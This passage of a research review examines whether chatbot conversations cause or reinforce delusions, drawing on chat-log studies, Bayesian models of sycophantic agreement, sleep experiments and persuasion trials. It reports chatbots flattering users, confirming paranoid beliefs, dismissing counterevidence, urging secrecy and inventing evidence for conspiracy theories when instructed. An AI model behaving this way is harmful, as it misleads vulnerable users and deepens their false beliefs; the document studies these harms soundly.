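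More messages tend to follow declarations of love, but this doesn't show that the declarations keep people talking. Halfway through, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left, while one of 100 has 50. Comparing messages at the same relative point therefore mostly compares long conversations with short ones. If romance is more common in long conversations, more messages will tend to follow it even if it has no effect on length. A user who has fallen in love with a chatbot also has reason both to write romantic messages and to keep talking. Moore and colleagues accept that these topics could be either a cause or a result of heavy use.

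The way the sample was chosen makes it even harder to say what caused the delusions. The researchers included only logs with signs of delusions, and they had no comparison group of people who had used the same chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. GPT-4o may have praised those people in 65% of its messages too, in which case praise alone could not explain why these 19 became deluded. If it praised them less, that might be because they proposed fewer theories of the universe. To study cause, researchers would need at least to compare the two groups, and preferably to know what each user believed at the start.

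### Who brought the idea?

Moore and colleagues' summaries of each of the 19 users are more helpful on this question than the percentages. In most of the summaries, the user brought the subject and much of the belief. One user supplied a lot of text about AI consciousness. Another proposed inventions, and the chatbot encouraged them. Several users began with fiction or role play. One wrote a screenplay with the chatbot, had it play a recurring character, and fell in love after it wrote love letters.

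In at least three cases, though, the chatbot supplied something central:

- A user came to believe in a way of seeing into the future, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics.
- Another asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot came up with a "Stillness Wave Theory" that the two then developed together.
- A third doubted that AI was sentient enough to bring articles and friends' accounts as counterevidence. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress.

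The third case is the clearest example of persuasion, because the user offered evidence against the belief and the chatbot disputed that evidence. It was also unusual, since Gemini labelled only 2.7% of chatbot messages as dismissing counterevidence. That figure may be low partly because few users offered any.

In the model built by Mehta and colleagues, a delusional message from a user had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but half of that effect was gone within half a turn. A delusional message from the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on the user, which became the larger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasted longest, with a half-life of about two and a half turns. In these logs, users tended to cause sudden rises in delusional talk, and chatbots kept it going. The model only includes whether a message endorses some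 delusion, so it can't show who thought of a particular one.

*Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 15 cases, many from the press, and found three recurring themes: spiritual revelations, a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic attachment to an AI. The conversations often began with practical tasks and turned into a fixation. The researchers think chatbots reinforced delusional beliefs in these cases but did not cause new schizophrenia. However, journalists choose dramatic stories and can rarely establish whether someone had been unwell before.

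For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues coded 185 reports of harm that users, relatives and friends had sent to the Human Line Project. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The true share could be higher, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about whether the chatbot had agreed. It included one about whether the person had called the AI conscious, which may partly explain why this was the most common theme (47 of the 102). The reports come from the same support group as many of Moore and colleagues' logs, so the two studies are not independent. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of how newer chatbots respond, uses transcripts from 18 users of the same kind.

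### Ordinary conversations with Claude

People join a support group because something has gone wrong, so their logs can't show how chatbots behave with other users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones, and did not read any themselves.

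The model classified 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, as having severe potential for "reality distortion", meaning that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or given the user made-up information. In 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100, the user also appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. These are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania.

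The severe rate is also rather uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the ratings people gave when they checked, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. Moderate cases were about five times as common as severe ones, so if the model had rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, these errors would make up more than half of the severe total.

Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, followed by precise claims about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. Most users sought validation and built on what they received, few tested it against reality, and most conversations escalated. In one group of conversations, users began with suspicions about technical glitches or coincidences and asked whether they were crazy. Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users came to believe that many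 people were stalking and watching them in an organised way.

Anthropic, which employs two of the four researchers, writes in its own summary that users are "not being passively manipulated" because they ask for these answers. This description fits the findings, but it could understate the product's responsibility. The right answer to "am I crazy?" might be yes. If Claude replies that the conspiracy is real, it has given a bad answer to someone who asked for its opinion.

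### Persuasion or elaboration?

In most of the transcripts, the user seems to bring a wish, a suspicion or a theory, and the chatbot adds detail, apparent evidence and confidence. This describes Ms. A's case, most of Moore and colleagues' 19 users and the main pattern in the Claude data, which did not come from people reporting harm. The chatbot seems to introduce the belief and persuade the user of it in only a minority of transcripts. The Danish man's case is harder to classify.

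When a chatbot elaborates on a user's own suspicion, the content of its replies can still contribute to the delusion by turning that suspicion into a certainty. The encouragement was in the text, unlike a warning that someone imagines in a weather forecast. We can't tell from the logs how much difference it made. Some of these people might have become just as certain if the chatbot had disagreed with them, or if they had talked to nobody.

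### Does conviction fade when people stop?

If the chatbot's replies were keeping a delusion going, the delusion should weaken once the replies stop. There is little evidence on this. Ms. A recovered in hospital, but her doctors were also changing her medication at the time. After her second stay she planned to use ChatGPT only for work, and the published account ends there.

The Danish man recovered without taking antipsychotics, including the olanzapine he was prescribed, and three weeks after leaving hospital he no longer had delusions. On the ward he had kept writing to ChatGPT, and it had kept confirming his beliefs. Staff thought he was improving during that time, but he later said that he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out. His apparent improvement is therefore weak evidence that a delusion can weaken while a chatbot is still endorsing it. His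 psychiatrists do not report when he stopped these conversations, and mania usually passes eventually, so it is unclear whether stopping helped him recover.

Of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues coded, 8 described a recovery and 30 described ongoing symptoms. The rest did not clearly describe either. Nobody had asked relatives and friends whether the person had recovered or stopped using the chatbot, so the figures can't be used to compare people who stopped with people who continued.

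The Claude study could only observe people who were still using Claude. Most of those who had apparently acted on a false belief went on believing it and kept rating the conversations favourably. By contrast, users who had sent messages that Claude drafted often said they regretted doing so, perhaps because an angry reply from a partner is hard to overlook.

Attachment may also outlast the belief. One of Moore and colleagues' users told the chatbot "you're just an AI" and suspected it of lying, but refused to abandon it because a good friend would not leave after one fight. Suddenly losing a chatbot can also be dangerous, as it was for the Florida man who grieved for a ChatGPT persona.

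Even if many people recovered after they stopped using the chatbot, it would be hard to tell whether stopping helped. Some presumably stop because they have already begun to doubt the belief, and others because they are in hospital, where they also get sleep, company and medication.

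## By what steps could chatbot use start or strengthen a delusion?

Researchers have proposed two ways chatbot use could lead to a delusion. In the first, the user treats the chatbot's statements as evidence, and a suspicion grows into a certainty. This would mostly be a content effect. In the second, the user stays up late, sleeps too little and sees fewer people, which could make psychosis more likely whatever the messages say. This would mostly be a medium effect, and the same person could easily suffer both.

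### How much weight does a user give the chatbot?

People believe most things because someone told them. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) treats a chatbot's statements as testimony, meaning information about the world that seems to come from somebody. How far testimony shifts a belief depends on how reliable the source seems and how firmly the person already held the belief. A man would probably dismiss a stranger's claim that his neighbour was a spy, but he might take it seriously from a colleague he had trusted for years.

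Morrin and colleagues argue that developers' choices can make a chatbot seem more like a colleague without making it more accurate. A chatbot with a long memory can bring up what the user wrote last week, which makes it seem dependable and lets a private theme build into a story. A warm, agreeable tone may make users more willing to accept what they read, while openly expressing uncertainty may make them slower to accept it. Quick replies keep people in the conversation, when slower ones would give them time to ask somebody else.

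Parts of this have some support. The paper cites a study in which longer answers made people more confident even though they were no more accurate. In another, taking a chatbot's advice was more strongly associated with thinking it intelligent than with thinking it conscious, so a user may not need to believe that a chatbot is conscious to be misled by it. In an older simulation, false beliefs that were certain and uncorrectable became more likely when advisers were reliable only some of the time. A chatbot that is right about tax forms but wrong about a user's supposed secret mission would be such an adviser.

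Most of the account still consists of predictions. One is that an agreeable chatbot will shift people's beliefs faster if their dopamine activity is raised, for example by stimulants, and more slowly if they take antipsychotics. To confirm the part about stimulants, researchers would have to show that an agreeable chatbot has a bigger effect on people who take them than on people who don't. Finding more delusions among chatbot users on stimulants would not be enough, because stimulants can cause psychosis without a chatbot.

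### What should ten agreements do to a belief?

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that her colleagues are secretly filming her, or odds of 1 to 99. She describes her suspicion to a chatbot ten times, and it agrees each time. By Bayes' rule, each agreement should multiply her odds by the probability that the chatbot would agree if she were right, divided by the probability that it would agree if she were wrong.

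| What she assumes about the chatbot | Each agreement multiplies her odds by | Her belief after ten agreements |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees with 80% of true suspicions and 40% of false ones | 2 | About 91% |
| It agrees with 99% of true suspicions and 90% of false ones | 1.1 | About 2.6% |
| It agrees with every suspicion, true or false | 1 | 1% |

Doubling odds of 1 to 99 ten times gives 1,024 to 99, or about 91%. Multiplying them by 1.1 ten times gives only about 2.6 to 99, or about 2.6%. If the chatbot would agree whether or not the belief were true, its agreement is not evidence, and she should stay at 1%.

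The chatbot's words could be identical in all three rows. A warm tone or a long memory doesn't make the chatbot's agreement better evidence, but it might lead her to double the odds she gives her worry each time the chatbot agrees, when she should multiply them by 1.1 at most. Repeated doubling would turn a remote worry into near-certainty.

Small weights can also add up. If each agreement had a weight of 1.1, she would need about 73 of them to reach 91%, and some of the people in the chat logs exchanged thousands of messages. But this calculation treats every agreement as independent evidence. A chatbot that can see its own earlier replies is more like one witness repeating himself than 73 witnesses, so a careful listener would give the repetitions almost no weight.

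The effect also depends on how likely the person thought the idea was at the start. Someone who began at 20% would reach about 39% after ten agreements that each multiplied the odds by 1.1. The same mild encouragement therefore adds more to a suspicion that is already strong, which fits the transcripts in which users bring up the idea themselves.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a chatbot that supplies examples instead of just agreeing. Suppose a man suspects that he is under surveillance and asks what else to look for. The chatbot lists things he would see if he were right, such as the same car on two days. Each item fits his theory because the chatbot started from it. If he treats the items as independent evidence, he will become more and more certain without learning anything about the world. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically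 that this can happen to someone with no bias towards confirming evidence, provided he wrongly assumes that the examples reflect the world. The results of their experiment with volunteers were consistent with this.

### Can a perfectly rational user spiral?

Chandra and colleagues, whose simulated user could become sure of something false even when the chatbot told no lies, spell out the process in more detail. Their user wants to know whether something is true, for example whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are safe, and each round of conversation has four steps:

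1. The user states an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. Some of the time it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
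4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always reports a true fact chosen at random.

She starts at 50%, and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted a spiral as "catastrophic" whenever she became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Each report of danger multiplies her odds by 1.5 (60 divided by 40) and each report of safety divides them by 1.5, so she reaches 99% once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by 12.

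Spirals hardly ever happened when the chatbot was never sycophantic. They happened significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was. In that last case, the chatbot invented all the support the user needed, and her early opinions determined which belief she ended up with. A chatbot that made up claims at random, without regard to her opinion, caused fewer spirals. The harm therefore came partly from the feedback between her opinions and the sycophantic chatbot's replies, not only from the falsehoods.

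Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals rarer but did not end them. Only 40% of the facts point towards danger, but the chance that at least one of the two facts in a round does is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. If she voices a worry, a sycophantic chatbot can therefore support it truthfully 64% of the time. In the other 36% of rounds, both facts point towards safety and the chatbot has to report one of them, which is why the restriction helps.

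The researchers also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and works out how much as they talk. She spiralled much less often. When the chatbot was extremely sycophantic, she noticed, stopped learning from it and stayed near 50%. Moderate sycophancy, in 10% to 50% of replies, was still more dangerous than none, because enough of the replies were informative for her to keep listening. A truthful sycophant was more effective against this user than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. Something similar happened to Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He began to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but carried on spiralling.

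The model leaves out a great deal, including any source of information besides the chatbot. Its user also starts out evenly divided on whether the false belief is true, while few people would be that unsure about, for example, whether they have a mission to save Europe. Spirals were rarer at every level of sycophancy when she started closer to the truth. But the model may understate the risk for frightened people, because its user voices a belief she considers 1% likely only once in a hundred rounds. A frightened person might ask about an unlikely fear every night and receive far more agreement with it.

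A bigger gap in the model is that she never stops responding to evidence. Even at 99% confidence, twelve more reports of safety than of danger would bring her back to about 50%, so she is badly misinformed rather than deluded. The model can explain how someone becomes very confident, but not why they stay confident after their family argues with them. That might require an illness, or a chatbot that explains away the family's objections.

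Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That claim seems too strong when the ideal reasoner trusts the chatbot completely, because a stubborn person who ignores everything the chatbot says is safer despite reasoning worse.

### Is it a shared delusion?

The chatbot in this model follows the same rule throughout, but a real chatbot's replies can drift as the conversation gets longer. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop called bidirectional belief amplification, in which the chatbot validates a fear, the user writes more fearfully, and that text shapes the next reply.

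Dohnány and colleagues simulated conversations between an employee and a chatbot, with a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, playing each role. Every conversation began with the employee worrying that colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. Some employees were more paranoid than others, and the chatbot had one of six characters, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. The researchers ran 300 conversations of ten turns each, and another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The chatbot's paranoia predicted the employee's in the next message (a coefficient of 0.374), and the employee's predicted the chatbot's (0.450).

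GPT-4o-mini wrote and marked both sides of the conversations, so the influence in both directions may only show that language models tend to continue a conversation in its existing tone. That is useful evidence about chatbots, but the researchers accept that they can learn little from it about how people think. Mehta and colleagues also found influence in both directions in the chat logs of real users, which are better evidence of how people respond to chatbots.

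*Folie à deux* ("madness of two") is a delusion that two people share. In the classic description by the psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close who is not psychotic. The latest diagnostic manuals no longer list it as a separate disorder. Nielsen and Osler object to comparing chatbot use to *folie à deux*. They argue that the comparison casts the chatbot as the insane partner, which makes no sense for a machine, and the user as someone who has merely picked up an absurd idea, when the user may be ill. Augustin and colleagues accept the comparison only as a metaphor, because a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that they use "belief" as shorthand for the chatbot's role.

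In most of the transcripts, the user brings the idea and the chatbot takes it up. If this is compared to a shared delusion, the user is more like the original patient and the chatbot more like the partner who takes on the delusion. The comparison is still imperfect, because a human partner also holds the delusion outside the conversation and may lose a job or a marriage over it, while the same chatbot may be agreeing with another user who believes the opposite.

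### The "amplification spiral"

Augustin and colleagues try to separate the chatbot's contribution into parts. They borrow the phrase "amplification spiral" from people who have been through one, and suggest that it arises when three tendencies come together:

- **Linguistic alignment:** the chatbot mirrors the user's vocabulary and sentence structure.
- **Hyperpersonalised generation:** it produces new material out of the user's own ideas and history.
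- **Sycophancy:** it validates the user without testing the idea against reality.

One user asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. The reply included sycophantic praise ("Great eye") and a list of supposed references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. The list went beyond flattery because it drew on his own life and fears. In an example of alignment, a man wrote in a panic, in short sentences, that he could not reach his AI partner. The chatbot usually wrote at length, but it answered him in short sentences too.

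Each tendency has separate evidence. In one study that Augustin and colleagues cite, 16 language models adapted to their partner's style, including message length and the use of small words such as "the" and "of". In another, of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved towards its style more gradually. But nobody has shown that closer mirroring makes delusions more likely, or that the three tendencies have a greater effect together than separately.

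The spiral is therefore a hypothesis, as Augustin and colleagues stress. They add that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, and concede that the hypothesis can't explain why only a minority of users are affected. An experiment could test convergence, the idea that the three tendencies amplify one another, using eight versions of a chatbot that cover every combination of the tendencies switched on or off. If the idea is right, switching off mirroring should help much more when the chatbot is also sycophantic and personal than when it is neither.

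### What lost sleep does

Unlike most friends, a chatbot is available at any hour. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists sleep disturbance from this constant availability, along with social withdrawal, among the ways chatbots might raise the risk of psychosis. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that compulsive use and lost sleep can do harm even when no single message is unsafe.

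Experiments have directly tested whether lost sleep leads to psychotic symptoms. In *Disrupting Sleep* (Reeve, Emsley and colleagues, 2017), 68 healthy volunteers limited themselves to four hours of sleep for three nights in one week and slept normally for three nights in another, in random order. They slept for an estimated five and a quarter hours on the short nights and seven on the normal ones, based on wrist monitor data. Compared with normal sleep, the short nights raised paranoia by 0.38 standard deviations, disorganised thinking by 0.64 and hallucinations by 0.87. These experiences were mild and did not amount to psychosis. The average hallucination score rose from 0.4 to 1.2 points. People who had reported more paranoia or hallucinations beforehand were affected more.

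Much of the effect seemed to come from mood. *Towards an Integrative Account of Potential Mechanisms* notes that stress accounted for about 43% of the effect on hallucinations in this experiment. The volunteers did not become quicker to jump to conclusions when guessing which jar a series of beads came from. That counts slightly against the idea that tired users are more easily persuaded because they need less evidence, though the bead task is very different from a conversation about a secret mission.

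Three nights of short sleep did not change healthy participants' grandiosity either. This matters more for the chatbot cases, because many AI-associated delusions concern great discoveries or special missions. Lost sleep therefore explains paranoid delusions better than grandiose ones. However, Reeve and colleagues excluded anyone with a psychiatric history or signs of a mood disorder, so lost sleep could still contribute to grandiose delusions in people prone to mania.

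Freeman, Sheaves and colleagues (2017) ran the opposite experiment, trying to improve people's sleep, in *The effects of improving sleep on mental health (OASIS)*. They randomly assigned 3,755 British students with insomnia to an online course of therapy for it or to their usual care. After ten weeks the therapy had greatly reduced insomnia (by 1.11 standard deviations) and slightly reduced paranoia (by 0.19) and hallucinations (by 0.24). Many students dropped out, and the students knew which treatment they were getting, but both experiments suggest that poor sleep does cause paranoia, though the effect is modest at ordinary levels of poor sleep.

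More extreme sleep loss may be worse. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) draws on historical studies because researchers now consider it unethical to keep people awake for more than 48 hours. In those studies, symptoms moved towards psychosis the longer people stayed awake. Modern experiments are less consistent about paranoia. *The role of sleep dysfunction in the occurrence of delusions and hallucinations* describes one experiment in which paranoia rose after 56 hours awake, and another in which a single sleepless night raised neither paranoia nor delusional thinking.

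None of these experiments involved chatbots, so they support the step from lost sleep to symptoms but not the step from chatbot use to lost sleep. If a man would otherwise have stayed up just as late watching videos, the chatbot did not cause his lost sleep.

### Fewer people to disagree

Isolation can affect belief as well as daily life. Suppose the woman who reached 91% confidence after the chatbot agreed with her ten times tells a friend, who says the idea is absurd. If she trusts the friend enough to divide her odds by ten, her confidence falls to about 51%. A second friend who independently reached the same opinion, and whose judgment she values as much, would lower it to about 9%. If she has stopped seeing both friends, she stays at 91%, even though the chatbot's messages are the same.

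The evidence that chatbots isolate people is weaker than the evidence about sleep. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies by OpenAI and MIT in which heavy use was associated with loneliness and emotional dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants, but lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Dohnány and colleagues also suggest that socially anxious people may come to prefer a companion that can't reject them, which would give them fewer chances to test their ideas on other people.

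Isolation can also result from what a chatbot says. Chatbots have reportedly advised some users to see less of their family and friends, and the Danish man's chatbot encouraged secrecy. Changing the chatbot's replies might help a user who withdraws because of such advice, but it might not help one who withdraws because the conversations take up all of his evenings.

### Why the order of events is hard to establish

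Suppose a man's records show long nights with a chatbot in March and a delusion in April. The chatbot may have kept him awake and made him ill. But the illness may have begun in February, with broken sleep and a sense that something was wrong, and he may have turned to the chatbot because he was awake and frightened. Morrin and colleagues themselves suggest that heavy use could be a search for reassurance by someone whose world is already becoming unpredictable.

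Sleep problems are very common in early psychosis. Freeman and Waite (2025), in *Sleep and circadian difficulties in schizophrenia*, describe a study in which 80% of 60 patients had a diagnosable sleep disorder. They think that poor sleep and psychotic experiences worsen each other and share some genetic and environmental causes, but that poor sleep has the larger effect. Patients' memories are consistent with either problem coming first. Everyone interviewed for *Sleep Disturbances, Psychosis Symptoms, and Suicidal Ideation in First Episode Psychosis* recalled losing more and more sleep before their first episode, but some also said that voices kept them awake.

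Daily measurements avoid relying on memory. In *Associations between disturbed sleep and attenuated psychotic experiences*, Formica, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues (2024) prompted 76 young people at high risk of psychosis to answer questions ten times a day for six days. Waking more often in the night predicted slightly more paranoia and feelings of unreality the next day, while daytime symptoms did not predict the following night's sleep. This is weak evidence that disturbed sleep is the cause. The researchers compared three aspects of sleep with seven symptoms, and only two of the 21 combinations showed a clear link, one of which might have arisen by chance. Six days is also too short to show how an illness begins.

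Formica and colleagues recruited these young people between 2010 and 2015, so their data can't show where chatbot use would fit into the sequence. To show that, a study would need to measure sleep, symptoms and chatbot use starting before heavy use began. Even then, a hidden early stage of illness might be causing the changes in all three.

### Which observations would favour each route?

Changing one thing at a time would be more informative than establishing which came first.

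| Observation | Route it favours |
|---|---|
| With equal hours of use and equal sleep, people become more convinced when the chatbot agrees than when it questions them | Belief |
| Conviction rises during a single daytime conversation, before the user has lost any sleep | Belief |
| Overnight use increases paranoia equally whether the chatbot agrees, disagrees or discusses football | Body and daily life |
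| A delusion weakens once the user sleeps properly, although the chatbot keeps endorsing it | Body and daily life |

Morrin and colleagues suggest that clinicians record what happens when a patient stops using the chatbot for a while, and report that delusional conviction sometimes fades. But this would not distinguish the routes, because someone who stops no longer receives the chatbot's agreement and may also start going to bed on time. Limiting the patient to daytime use of the same chatbot, or keeping the hours the same and changing how it responds, would be more informative.

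If both changes helped, both routes could be at work. Morrin and colleagues suspect that lost sleep makes people rely more on the chatbot and check their beliefs less with other people. If so, the chatbot's agreement should strengthen a belief more in people who are short of sleep than in those who are rested. An experiment that varied only the replies, or only the sleep, would not show this difference.

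## What happens when experiments change the message and the channel separately?

Researchers can't ethically try to give people delusions, so the randomised trials measure ordinary beliefs, such as political opinions, conspiracy theories and views about who was right in a quarrel. But unlike studies of chat logs, these trials can change the message while keeping the channel the same, or the other way round.

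### Conversation or a written message

The largest trials were three experiments on British politics, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In these, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. In most conditions a chatbot then argued for one side, but some participants instead read a 200-word message written by the same model. Compared with a control group that nobody tried to persuade, the message moved opinions by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversation moved them by a further 2.9 and 3.6 points, or about half as much again. (Hackenburg and colleagues give the first increase as 41%, but it is 48% when calculated from their own figures.) A month later, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

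This apparent medium effect could also come from the words, which were not the same. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so participants probably read much more than 200 words of argument, and the chatbot could answer their objections.

Conversation added less in a study of conspiracy theories. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to a chatbot lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they tried to find out why. In one of the paper's two new experiments, 903 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and their reasons for believing it. Belief then fell by 14.6 points out of 100 in those who discussed the theory with GPT-5.2, by 11.8 in those who read a single message GPT-5.2 wrote in reply to their account, and by 1.4 in those who chatted about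 something unrelated. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the effect of conversation (95% credible interval 58% to 101%), so the back-and-forth may have added a good deal or nothing. Conversation may add less when the message already answers a person's own reasons.

Another experiment changed how fast the chatbot wrote and how much. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with elite competitive debaters, who argued with members of the public by text. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI, it moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did. In the first round, the debaters took about a minute and a half per reply and wrote about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage disappeared (0.0 points, 95%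 confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Few people could write that much that quickly, so speed and length are partly properties of the medium. But a shorter reply also contains fewer claims, so the restriction changed the content too. Because the experiment did not separate length from delay, it can't test Morrin and colleagues' suggestion that slower replies would help by giving people time to ask somebody else.

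### The same chatbot, introduced as a person

People might believe a chatbot because they think machines are objective. To test this, researchers can keep the chatbot the same and change what they tell people about it.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people, of whom 506 believed a conspiracy theory and 449 believed some other claim that experts reject. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other claims, and what participants were told about their partner made no significant difference. But the deception only partly worked. Of those who thought they had been assigned an expert, 45% later described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote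 too little to tell.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did find that belief fell more when people thought they were debating a human. The 554 participants, from the US and UK, had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a related conspiracy theory. After a debate with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, belief fell by 7.1 points in people who knew it was an AI. The fall was 5.9 points larger in people who thought they were talking to a trainee journalist, a trainee social worker or a communication student. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral. However, the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and they had no reason to remove similarly suspicious people from the AI group. The human-label group may therefore have been more trusting.

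What people hear about a chatbot can also make it less convincing. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT's attempts to correct misconceptions about economics were less persuasive when the researchers had described it as politically biased.

Together, these results count against the idea that chatbots persuade mainly because people defer to machines. They don't test Østergaard's suggestion that it is unsettling to talk to something that seems alive but isn't, because the experiments measured agreement, not distress. If Ballot and colleagues are right, a user who comes to see a chatbot as a person might trust it more, but their participants believed there was a real human, which is different from believing that a machine has come alive.

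### Removing the facts

In the other experiment in *Just the Facts*, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| What changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 |
| The chatbot tried to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The chatbot wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
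| The researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The chatbot used no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change, removing facts, clearly mattered. The chatbot still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and it persuaded people much less. The chat window was the same and the chatbot was just as friendly, so this is good evidence of a content effect.

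The chatbot that tried only to inform built much less rapport than the standard one (1.42 standard deviations less, as rated by another model) but worked about as well, which suggests warmth was not essential. However, each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half the whole effect, so rapport could still contribute modestly.

The political experiments also suggest that chatbots persuade through information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave their chatbots one of eight persuasive strategies. Telling a chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Giving it information about the user added only 0.4 points. That figure may understate the effect of personalisation in long private conversations, because the researchers chose the political issues,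 whereas a user with an unusual belief chooses the subject and supplies the personal details.

The claims did not have to be accurate to persuade people. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it became more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Telling another model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

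Augustin and colleagues suggest that feeling understood and validated might draw people into a belief, regardless of what the chatbot is validating. The results on rapport provide little support for this idea, but the chatbots in those studies were contradicting people. A warm tone might matter more when the chatbot also agrees with them.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Trials that correct false beliefs don't show whether chatbots can create them just as easily. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o.

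| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

In the first two experiments, opposite arguments in the same chat window left people about 25 points apart. The channel can't explain that difference, because it was the same for everyone.

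Telling the chatbot to be accurate reduced its power to mislead by about two-thirds. This was partly because it sometimes refused to promote the theory, and in those conversations it often argued against it. Even when it promoted the theory, it had only 64% of the standard version's effect. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, much as the truthful but sycophantic chatbot did in Chandra and colleagues' simulation.

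In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote the theory. GPT-5.2 mostly declined or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

Correction reversed the new beliefs. One participant began 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After talking to the standard GPT-4o, which invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure. The researchers then revealed the deception and had the chatbot correct its false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%. In the first experiment, the correction lowered average belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. People whom a chatbot had persuaded were not much more willing to post in favour of the theory on social media.

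The researchers made these corrections within minutes and could explain exactly what had happened. Someone who has spent a month developing a theory with a chatbot may have told their family about it, lost friends over it or spent money on it, and would have more to lose by giving it up.

### Chatbots that agree, stay neutral or disagree

In most transcripts from real cases, the chatbot agreed with the user, and nobody had told it to promote anything. Trials that vary a response pattern, namely how readily a chatbot agrees, are therefore closer to those cases, although most of these trials concern everyday problems.

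*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, describes two such experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply that either took their side or did not. In the other, people discussed a past conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Sycophancy made people less inclined to repair the relationship. The experiments cover both written text and dialogue, but we can't use them to fill in the invented two-by-two table from earlier, because the conflicts were imaginary in one and real in the other.

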